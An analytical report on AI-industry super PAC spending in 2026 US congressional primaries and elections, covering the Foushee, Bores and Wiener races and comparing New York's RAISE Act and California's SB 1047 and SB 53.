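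The same PAC spent about $234,000 on Alex Mealer, a Republican in the 9th District, before the March vote, and more than $400,000 in the runoff on supporting her and attacking her opponent. The choice was surprising because the PAC's network opposes preemption, while Mealer told The Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules and would help write Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state laws considered too burdensome. Transformer noted that neither Mealer nor Colin Allred, the Democrat whom Public First supported in Texas, had much of a public record on AI, though a Public First representative told it that both had expressed "strong views" privately.

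Allred, a former member of Congress, was closer to the network's stated position. He wanted a federal framework that left state laws in place. The network had spent almost $150,000 on him by the end of March. His campaign website had a chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude, that played the character of his puppy. His opponent, Representative Julie Johnson, said the chatbot was spreading misinformation.

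### Valerie Foushee and the objection to AI money

Public First spent its largest sum of the March primaries on Valerie Foushee, the Democratic representative for North Carolina's 4th District. The seat is safe for Democrats, and Foushee won 79 percent of the vote in November. Her competitive race was the primary against Nida Allam, a 32-year-old Durham County commissioner with support from the party's left.

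Foushee had already beaten Allam in 2022, with help from more than $3 million in late outside spending. The American Prospect (2026) attributed $2.1 million of it to the super PAC of the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC. Just over $1 million came from a group tied to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency financier who later went to prison. Foushee has since renounced AIPAC money, but her critics were ready to see any new outside spending as a repeat of 2022.

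This time Allam's side initially spent more. In late February, The American Prospect (2026) wrote that Foushee had been about $1 million behind in spending before AI money arrived. Allam refused help from super PACs funded by corporations, but progressive groups spent heavily to support her. The largest, American Priorities PAC, spent more than $1 million, according to Carolina Political Review's *A Triangle Primary Race PAC-ed with Surprise*.

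Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's Democratic arm, had spent nearly $700,000 on Foushee by February 25 and added about $800,000 within a day. Its final total was $1.62 million, almost three times what her campaign had raised by February 11. Article One, a group with no connection to AI, also spent $600,000. INDY Week suggested that Public First was probably interested in Foushee because she had recently become co-chair of the House Democrats' commission on AI.

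#### Allam's case against the money

Allam made the spending a main theme of the last weeks of her campaign. She campaigned with Senator Bernie Sanders, supported his proposed moratorium on data centers and opposed a data center planned in Apex. Foushee did not support the Apex project either, but thought local leaders should decide. At an event near the site, Allam accused the AI company behind the spending for Foushee of trying to clean up its image.

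The United States and Israel attacked Iran three days before the vote. According to The Intercept (2026), Allam's closing advertisement linked Foushee to the war through Anthropic, whose model Claude the military had reportedly used in the strikes.

The progressive group Justice Democrats made a similar argument in a fundraising email, *Don't let an AI super PAC buy this election* (2026), which called Foushee friendly to AI and "Big Tech". These critics cared little that Public First wanted stricter rules than Leading the Future. They thought that a company that expects regulation should not help choose the people who will write it, and that its idea of sensible regulation would probably exclude anything that threatens its business. In this race, the network did spend against the candidate who wanted to go further on data centers.

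Critics were imprecise in calling the super PAC Anthropic's, because the company had barred the nonprofit Public First Action from spending Anthropic's grant on federal elections. The label was understandable, since Anthropic was the nonprofit's only disclosed donor in March. Foushee said that contributions did not affect her work in Congress and listed regulating AI among her priorities.

#### The result

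Foushee won with 61,776 votes to Allam's 60,605, or 49.2 percent to 48.2. A third candidate received 3,274 votes, more than Foushee's margin. Allam could have asked for a recount but conceded the next day. In her concession, quoted in NOTUS's *Rep. Valerie Foushee Defeats a Primary Challenge From the Left*, she complained that the AI lobby had "just bought its first seat in Congress".

Of all the March contests, the race between Foushee and Allam is the one AI money is most likely to have decided. Allam would have won if 586 of Foushee's voters, less than 0.5% of everyone who voted, had chosen her instead. An extra $1.62 million in the last two weeks could plausibly have changed that many votes, but so could Article One's $600,000 or Foushee's endorsements. The AI money also gave Allam something to campaign against, and nobody knows how many votes that won her.

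Chris Cooper, a North Carolina political scientist, told NOTUS that AI money was unlikely to become as toxic among Democrats as AIPAC's.

### Illinois

Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC, backed two former Illinois members of Congress who wanted to return. By the final week it had spent $1.1 million on Melissa Bean in the 8th District, who won, and $1.4 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd, who lost, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*.

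AI groups were not the largest spenders in either race. One group linked to AIPAC spent $3.9 million on Bean, and another spent nearly $4.4 million on Donna Miller, the county commissioner who beat Jackson. White's *90% of crypto's Illinois primary spending failed to achieve its objective* points out that Bean was already leading in the polls. Jackson was a riskier choice because he had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Heartland Signal's *Donna Miller projected to win Illinois 2nd District seat* reports that he published an opinion piece about the benefits of AI in January, and that Leading the Future committed more than $1 million to the race in the following weeks.

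Public First's role in Illinois is uncertain. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million attacking Jackson. But the later count of FEC filings found no Public First spending against any Democrat, and Rogelberg said in June that the two sides had opposed each other directly only in New York's 12th District.

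Meta's state committee did worse than either network. It spent about $750,000 on four candidates for the Illinois legislature, and only one won. The cryptocurrency industry lost much more money, mainly in the Senate primary.

Progressives in Illinois complained about the advertisements as well as the money. Adam Green of the Progressive Change Campaign Committee told Brown that corporations were paying to present their preferred candidates as "fearless progressives". He worried that Democrats would elect people who talked about progressive policies but did not vote for them.

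### How strong the candidates already were

After the first night, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had gone "3-for-3" and called Public First's results mixed. Leading the Future strategist Zac Moffatt promoted the early wins, and Fox News credited the network's advertising with lifting Buckhout above a crowded field. Those wins are less impressive because the candidates had other advantages.

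| Candidate | AI network's spending | Position apart from AI money | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R), Texas 10th | Leading the Future, $747,550 | Trump's endorsement | Won without a runoff |
| Jessica Steinmann (R), Texas 8th | Leading the Future, $511,025 | Trump's endorsement | Won with 68% |
| Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future, $509,067 | 2024 nominee; far more money than her rivals | Won by 5 points |
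| Melissa Bean (D), Illinois 8th | Leading the Future, $1.1 million | Led the polls; $3.9 million from an AIPAC-linked group | Won |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D), Illinois 2nd | Leading the Future, $1.4 million | Well known, but with a fraud conviction | Lost |
| Valerie Foushee (D), North Carolina 4th | Public First, $1.62 million | Incumbent, but behind in spending | Won by 1 point |
| Carlos De La Cruz (R), Texas 35th | Public First, $1.49 million | Trump's endorsement; second in the first round | Won the runoff |

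Transformer concluded that Leading the Future was claiming "sure-fire winners" as its own, while Public First was spending where money might change the result, which is broadly right for March. Transformer argued that Gober's and Steinmann's races were never close because both candidates avoided runoffs. That is convincing for Steinmann, who won 68 percent, but weaker for Gober, because American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising in his favor. Without that advertising he might have faced a runoff, though with Trump's endorsement he would probably have won it.

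Axios also expected all three March 3 winners to reach Congress, because their districts leaned Republican. Gober won the general election by 7.5 points, but Buckhout lost to the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, by 3.4 points, so the half-million dollars spent on her nomination did not add an ally in Congress.

Success rates for the whole primary season need the same caution. In *Election results*, White examined 88 seats where AI or cryptocurrency super PACs had spent money during the primaries, and found that they got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 percent. But only 72 percent of the dollars went to the winning side. The first figure is higher because it gives an easy win the same weight as an expensive defeat, so a network can raise its success rate by backing a few more favorites.

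## Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

The most expensive AI contest of the 2026 elections was a Democratic primary in Manhattan on June 23. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's law on frontier AI. Public First and other groups spent about $19 million to support him. Bores lost by four percentage points to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who had co-sponsored the same law.

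The 12th District covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the top of Central Park, and has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to Michigan Public. Democrats there outnumber Republicans by more than six to one, so the winner of their primary would in effect be the next member of Congress. Jerry Nadler, who had held a House seat for more than three decades, was retiring. Bores, who was 35, represented part of the East Side in the State Assembly. He had a computer science degree and had worked for Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, before winning his Assembly seat in 2022. He entered the race for Congress in October 2025.

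### The RAISE Act

Bores's bill was the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores* reports that he consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting it and dropped a requirement for outside safety audits, which he said the industry refused to accept. The legislature passed the bill in mid-2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it imposed wide obligations "without adequate specificity", in a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Most of the changes copied California's law on frontier AI. The changes followed pressure from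 the technology industry, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the bill that the legislature passed, with the Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended law.

| | Bill passed in 2025 | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Those that train frontier models and have annual revenue above $500 million |
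| Harm the rules aim to prevent | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if it created an unreasonable risk of such harm | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
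| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

Both versions define a frontier model mainly as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the amended law, a large developer must publish and follow a plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks. These include a model giving expert help with biological weapons, carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision or escaping its developer's control. Before releasing a new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. Large developers will fund a new office in the Department of Financial Services to receive these reports. Smaller developers of frontier models have lighter reporting duties. Only the state attorney general can sue a company for breaking the rules on safety plans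 and reports.

The most important change removed the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the 2025 bill, the attorney general could have gone to court over a release that created an unreasonable risk. Under the amended law, the state can penalize a company for missing or misleading documents, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety plan. A company with a weak plan could probably comply by following it. The fines are also small, since $3 million is at most 0.6 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

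The amendments also narrowed what companies must report. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, now counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. The 2025 bill covered any theft that clearly raised the risk of a disaster. But the amendments also added the rules on internal use and a requirement that large developers disclose their main owners. Bores kept calling the law the strongest AI safety law in the country. That is defensible because it goes further than California's in some respects, but it is much weaker than the bill he first passed.

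### Leading the Future's first target

Leading the Future named Bores as its first target on November 17, 2025, while the bill was awaiting Hochul's decision. The heads of the network accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat in opening shot* (2025). Bores wrote in *Alex Bores: Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* (2026) that the network raised its pledge from "millions" to at least $10 million three weeks later, and that its founders had said publicly that they wanted to "make an example" of him.

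Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator* that the network later accepted the amended RAISE Act but kept attacking Bores, calling his views extreme. By then it objected to what he might do in Congress and to the example he set for other legislators. He wanted federal rules on AI development, chatbots and data centers.

Morten Bay, a research fellow at the University of Southern California, told Brown and colleagues that New York's 12th District was an odd investment for donors friendly to Trump because it was so liberal. Lasher, the main alternative to Bores, had supported the same bill. Leading the Future might therefore defeat a prominent author of AI rules, but it was unlikely to replace him with someone who wanted lighter ones.

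Bores used the announcement to raise money almost immediately, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*. He said that companies afraid of regulators who understood their business were "telling on themselves", a line Common Dreams put at the top of its report. He also thanked the super PAC for drawing attention to AI regulation. By June he was describing the spending against him as a credential and citing Franklin Roosevelt, who had welcomed the hatred of the rich in 1936.

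### What the advertisements attacked

In its first advertisement against Bores, in December, Leading the Future argued that AI laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Think Big, the network's Democratic super PAC, spent nearly $120,000 on it. The next advertisement, in January, cost $326,000 and was about immigration, according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

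That second advertisement accused Bores of making hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir by building and selling technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations. Its narrator said that "ICE is powered by Bores' tech", as Wright reported in *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*. In a heavily Democratic district, a link to ICE was likely to hurt Bores far more than his support for AI safety rules. Before the campaign against him began, Bores predicted that its attacks would have little to do with AI policy, according to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026).

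Bores sent Think Big and the television stations letters demanding they stop running the advertisement, which he called false and defamatory. He said he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract, had kept immigration work out of a Justice Department contract that he did work on, and had left the company over its dealings with ICE. City & State established that his time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract, which is much less than the advertisement alleged. It also noted that the controversy over the contract began well before he left.

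The attack had an obvious weakness because one of Leading the Future's donors was Joe Lonsdale, a Trump supporter who co-founded Palantir. Josh Vlasto, who helps run the network, replied that Lonsdale had given to its Republican super PAC, not to Think Big. That was unlikely to persuade many Democratic voters, since the same people ran both groups. Vlasto called Bores a hypocrite and demanded that he disclose all his work and pay at Palantir.

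### The money for Bores

Public First began spending on the race on February 19, 2026, with $450,000 in support of Bores. Leading the Future's side had already spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Public First co-founder Brad Carson wanted to show candidates that they could discuss AI policy without fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep", as he put it in NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*.

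The American Prospect reported that Guardrails Alliance, the Democratic group with money from technology workers, also spent $250,000 on two videos about how badly AI billionaires wanted Bores to lose. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, pledged about $3.5 million through a super PAC called You Can Push Back. Larsen said he got involved because of threats to make examples of candidates who wanted sensible regulation. He had co-founded Ripple, one of the main funders of Fairshake, so some of Bores's support came from the cryptocurrency industry, which had developed the tactics used against him.

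Larsen was an awkward ally in a Democratic primary. The Nation (2026) pointed out that he had backed a challenger to Senator Elizabeth Warren in 2024 and was helping lead a campaign against a proposed California wealth tax. Even so, Our Revolution, a progressive group affiliated with Bernie Sanders, endorsed Bores for his willingness to confront "the oligarchy".

The support let Bores's opponents argue that he was the candidate of big technology money. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy who was also running, told Bores in a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". The candidates also argued over big technology companies in a heated debate on June 4 (Izaguirre, 2026, *A Kennedy, Kellyanne Conway's ex-husband and a former Palantir data scientist debated*). Vlasto, whose own network had started the spending, said Anthropic and its investors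 were trying to send Bores to Congress.

Bores replied that the dispute was between people who wanted to regulate powerful companies and people who did not. Carson objected to descriptions of Public First as an Anthropic operation, and told Brown and colleagues that the group had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. That correction is fair, but it probably did not help Bores much, because voters who received mailers from several unfamiliar groups had no easy way to know which donors had paid for them.

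### Why the totals differ

The narrowest count covers only the two main networks. Sledge put their combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, which matches the sum of about $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him and $13.2 million from Public First for him.

Wider counts include the other groups that supported Bores. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* gives FEC figures of $19.26 million for him and $8.15 million against him, or $27.4 million in all. The $6 million gap between this total and Sledge's therefore comes from Bores's other supporters, and Larsen's pledge would account for a little over half of that gap.

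Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (The Next Web), reports that over $8.1 million was spent against Bores and about $15 million for him, and attributes the $15 million to Public First. That is nearly $2 million more than Public First's reported spending on the race, probably because it includes a second group's spending. The Verge Today put the pro-Bores total at $19.4 million, from two super PACs connected to Anthropic and a third connected to Larsen. Subtracting Larsen's $3.5 million leaves nearly $16 million, close to Stan's figure.

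Campbell and Wuthmann (2026), in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*, counted more than $39 million in spending by outside groups. That includes $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, who funded a super PAC for Lasher. Bloomberg's contribution was more than Leading the Future spent to defeat Bores.

All of these totals are very large for a House primary. Bores lost by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information. If that margin was about four percent of the vote, roughly 120,000 people voted, and AI groups spent more than $200 per voter.

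### Lasher's victory

Lasher won with 39 percent of the vote to 35 percent for Bores. Schlossberg received 11 percent, Nina Schwalbe 7 percent and George Conway, a lawyer known for his opposition to Trump, 6 percent, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Three other candidates were on the ballot.

Lasher, who was 44, represented the Upper West Side in the Assembly. He had worked for Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul, and all three supported him. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* (2026) dates Nadler's endorsement to February 9, ten days before Public First entered the race. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reported that Lasher presented himself as the most experienced candidate.

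Lasher differed from Bores on AI mainly by supporting a moratorium on building data centers, which Bores did not support. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, like Bores, campaigned on AI safety. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children.

A week before the vote, Carson had said that Lasher was also very good on AI and that "we win either way". But Public First would have had little reason to spend $13 million on a race it could not lose. Its aim was to show that an author of AI rules could survive an attack, and for that it needed Bores to win. Adam Kovacevich of the trade group Chamber of Progress likewise told Rogelberg that Public First had wanted to be able to claim it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

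### Why Bores lost

Local politics explains most of the result without reference to AI. Nadler, the retiring incumbent, and the governor both endorsed Lasher. He also had the support of a $10 million super PAC and a base on the West Side, which Nadler had represented for decades. According to Rogelberg, he was expected to win. Tara Innes, one of his campaign volunteers, told Campbell and Wuthmann that she found him the most knowledgeable on policy, realistic and likely to be effective. Her reasons match the case Lasher made for himself, though they don't show what other voters thought.

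AI policy gave voters little basis for choosing between the two leading candidates, because both had supported the same law. AI was also a low priority for most voters nationally. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which it ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other.

Bores may still have lost because of Leading the Future's advertisements. He would have won if about 2,500 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead, and millions of dollars of advertising about ICE could have changed that many votes. But his own supporters had more than twice as much to spend, and their advertisements could have won him at least as many votes. No published study separates the two effects.

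Many of Bores's supporters think the attack helped him overall. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Calvin credited the backlash with bringing Bores within a few thousand votes of Congress. Michigan Public also reported that the flood of ads and mailers seemed mainly to have made Bores better known. In a statement quoted in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, his campaign called the ads against him one of the most politically inept efforts in recent memory.

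The polling is weaker evidence than it seems. Bores had been a candidate for only about a month when Leading the Future named him, and a little-known legislator in a crowded field normally starts low and gains support as voters learn who is running. Some of his later support must also have come from $19 million of favorable advertising. Larsen's statement shows that Leading the Future provoked much of that money, so its attack almost certainly helped Bores raise funds. It is unknown whether the publicity alone won him more votes than the accusations about ICE lost him.

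Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the cryptocurrency industry's method failed for AI because Americans were beginning to care strongly about the technology. The Blue Rose survey only partly supports this, because AI was gaining importance but still ranked low. Piper wrote the day before the vote, so her verdict did not depend on whether Bores won.

### Whether the attack deterred other legislators

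A week before the primary, Bores wrote that if the attack on him succeeded, a "chilling effect" would spread to every statehouse and congressional office. He also wrote that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive seats to avoid talking about AI. Molly White, who tracks AI and cryptocurrency spending, did not expect one junior member of Congress to have much influence on federal AI rules, but she told Michigan Public that the winning side would use its victories to threaten other candidates.

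On that view, it hardly matters whether the advertisements caused the loss, because a state legislator considering an AI bill can see that Bores sponsored one, faced $8 million in attacks and lost. An opinion article in Common Dreams concluded after the primary that Leading the Future's approach "may be working". Kovacevich also dismissed attempts to present the result as a success for AI regulation. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed", he said in Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*.

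Leading the Future did not appear to treat the result as a warning to other candidates. Its election-night statement did not mention Bores and expressed support for a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign of that kind. Federal filings support this, since the $8.2 million spent against Bores made up nearly all of the network's reported spending against candidates in the entire election. Two days after the primary, the group announced $600,000 in support of a Republican House candidate in Arizona.

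Calvin argued that Leading the Future was frightening when it entered the race, but that politicians did not much fear it afterward. Calvin opposes the network, but Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump who was about to join OpenAI, also criticized it. Ball wrote that it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, because Lasher's data center moratorium might harm the industry more.

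Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory", and said pressure from Public First's super PACs had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI declined to comment on the network. The company had begun to support stronger state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. But the White House had also become more interested in regulating those models, so OpenAI had other reasons to change its position.

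One early sign that the threat had not silenced everyone came from Utah, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator who had criticized AI super PACs, won his state Senate contest on the same day as the New York primary. Axios reported that the White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill, and he said he would keep working on the issue. But Fiefia did not face an $8 million advertising campaign, and he had committed to the issue before Bores lost. Deterrence would show up mainly among legislators who quietly decided not to introduce a bill, and nobody has counted them.

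Those legislators would also have to consider whether anyone would defend them. Bores received more than two dollars of outside support for every dollar Leading the Future spent against him, which ought to reassure the next author of an AI bill. But his race accounted for over half of Public First's federal election spending. The group could not have spent as much on each of three or four candidates at once, and a legislator in a less prominent district might not expect its support.

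## Scott Wiener and other authors of state AI laws who ran for Congress

Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote California's law on frontier AI, also ran for Congress in 2026 and won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, has held since 1987. Public First spent at least $3 million supporting him. Leading the Future did not run a campaign against him like the one it ran against Bores, even though New York had copied much of its amended AI law from California's.

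### Which authors ran

| Candidate | State law | Seat | AI money for | AI money against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Wiener (D) | Wrote California's SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047 | California's 11th | At least $3 million from Public First | No sizable sum from Leading the Future | Won in November; led 55.5% to 44.5% when his opponent conceded |
| Alex Bores (D) | Co-wrote New York's RAISE Act | New York's 12th | $19.3 million | $8.2 million | Lost the June primary, 35% to 39% |
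| Micah Lasher (D) | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act | New York's 12th | Gained from the attacks on Bores | Faced the spending for Bores | Won the June primary |

The table covers laws on frontier AI, but legislators who wrote other kinds of AI law also ran for Congress. Manny Rutinel, a Democratic sponsor of Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, entered the race for the state's 8th District. His law covers automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending, while Wiener and Bores wrote rules about catastrophic risks.

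All three candidates in the table are Democrats. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose AI transparency bill the White House had opposed, ran for the state Senate instead of Congress. The races in the table therefore provide no evidence of how the networks would treat a Republican who wrote a frontier AI law.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Fortune (2026) dates AI companies' serious involvement in elections to 2024, when Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely before they began training. Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause a disaster, and they could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained.

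OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Critics argued that a developer cannot foresee everything other people will do with a general-purpose model. They also feared that the threat of lawsuits would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. Pelosi opposed the bill too, calling it more harmful than helpful. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a planned state agency from the bill and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for similar changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

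The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. New India Abroad summarized the objections, which were that the bill would stifle innovation, drive AI companies out of California and give a false sense of security because it did not properly target high-risk uses. Newsom made the last point in his veto message, writing that a small, specialized model might be as dangerous as a large one.

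### How SB 53 answered the objections

Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
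|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Companies with the main duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Harm the rules aim to prevent | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage |
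| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if it created an unreasonable risk | No ban |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

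Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller developers of frontier models have to disclose less. The law protects employees who work on safety if they report a serious danger, and it lets the attorney general sue large developers that break it.

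These changes dealt with most of the industry's complaints. A company that publishes an honest plan and follows it can release any model, so it no longer has to prove in court that a risk was reasonable. The revenue threshold also spares start-ups most of the paperwork.

SB 53 did much less to address Newsom's worry that the rules would target large models instead of dangerous uses, because it kept the same computing threshold. The revenue test arguably made that problem worse, because a new company with billions in investment but few customers could train a very powerful model and still avoid the main duties.

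The penalties fell most sharply. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on computing to train a model could have been fined up to $100 million for its first violation, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

The White House opposed even this weaker law. A draft of Trump's executive order on state AI laws called it a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. Wiener's opponents for Congress attacked the law as too weak.

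### The contest for Pelosi's seat

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. NOTUS's *The Race to Replace Nancy Pelosi Could Be All About Tech Regulation* reported that when Pelosi announced her retirement, technology consumer-rights groups hoped for a successor more skeptical of the industry. Wiener was already well known, mainly for his laws making housing easier to build. By the end of March he had raised more than $3.5 million from individual donors.

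Wiener's main opponents were two other Democrats. Saikat Chakrabarti, a software engineer, had worked on Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, and Justice Democrats supported him. Connie Chan was a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, and won Nancy Pelosi's endorsement in May. The June primary eliminated Chakrabarti, and Wiener and Chan advanced to the general election as the top two finishers.

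In April, Chakrabarti had said that Wiener watered down SB 53 after meeting industry lobbyists, cutting the highest fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowing whistleblower protections. He called the AI money behind Wiener a "reward" and said AI companies spent $1 million every 20 minutes. Only the largest developers spend at that rate, which comes to about $26 billion a year. But $1 million is a small fine for any company the main rules cover, at no more than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue.

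The claim of a reward is weaker. Public First wanted stronger safeguards than SB 53 contains, which gave it an obvious reason to support Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety law. Wiener had also tried a tougher bill first, and the governor vetoed it, so another bill with larger fines and a ban on dangerous releases might well have been vetoed too.

The race also involved a dispute over taxes. Wiener opposed a one-time state tax on billionaires and a San Francisco tax on the city's wealthiest companies. The Intercept (2026) noted that these positions matched the priorities of two leading donors to a super PAC that supported him. This gave voters a reason unrelated to AI rules to think Wiener was too close to rich technology investors.

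#### AI in the autumn campaign

Chan and Wiener both wanted to restrain AI but disagreed about how, according to Pho (2026) in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI*. Voters asked about AI often enough that canvassers had to learn how to answer. In an October debate, the candidates argued about the San Francisco Public Press's reporting on AI. Stoll (2026) complained in *Our AI Reporting Reached the Congressional Candidate Debates* that the exchange obscured the facts.

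Wiener's own use of AI caused him the most trouble. In August his campaign put up billboards for ConnieChan.ai, a chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude, posed as Chan and gave answers meant to criticize her record. The campaign counted more than 5,000 questions in 27 hours, according to Axios' *Scott Wiener's AI chatbot controversy, explained* (2026). Critics said some answers used stereotypes about the accent and citizenship of Chan, who had moved from Hong Kong as a teenager.

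Wiener first defended the chatbot as a parody and accused Chan's staff of asking it questions meant to provoke an offensive reply. Chan denied that her campaign had organized this. After Pelosi and other leading Democrats condemned the chatbot, Wiener took it down and apologized, saying it had "missed the mark". David Evan Harris, a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios that campaigns should expect biased answers from such systems and not simply blame hostile users.

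The episode was embarrassing for Wiener, who is known for his work on AI safety, though SB 53 would not have prevented it, because that law concerns disasters on a much larger scale. The episode also helped Chan connect Wiener with the industry. Her spokesman, Ian Krager, told the local news site 48 Hills (2026) that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI". The article's writer disclosed having a daughter on Chan's campaign staff.

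#### The result

Polls had suggested that Wiener's lead was shrinking after Pelosi endorsed Chan. Chan conceded on November 4, the day after the election, with Wiener ahead 55.5 percent to 44.5, according to *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes* (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026). An 11-point gap is fairly comfortable for a candidate whose opponent had the retiring member's support, though later articles called the race tight.

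Wiener now wants Congress to require safety tests, outside audits and a "kill switch" for AI models, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). All three were in SB 1047, but none are in SB 53. He went beyond both bills in December, when he called for a limit on the computing power that companies use for AI research and training, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*.

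### AI money in San Francisco

Public First's nonprofit arm made its largest known contribution to the race, $3 million, in October, three weeks before the election. That may have been more than Chan's own campaign had raised in total, according to Zhou (2026), in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift*. Zhou called the gift "another" $3 million, and Chakrabarti had complained of an AI super PAC as early as April, so the network's total support for Wiener was probably larger.

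The money went to a super PAC that supported Wiener, although Newsroom America described it as a contribution to his campaign. Anthropic (2026) had ruled out any use of its own $40 million in elections. Chan's supporters could still fairly say that a network with close ties to an AI company had paid for much of the outside help for Wiener.

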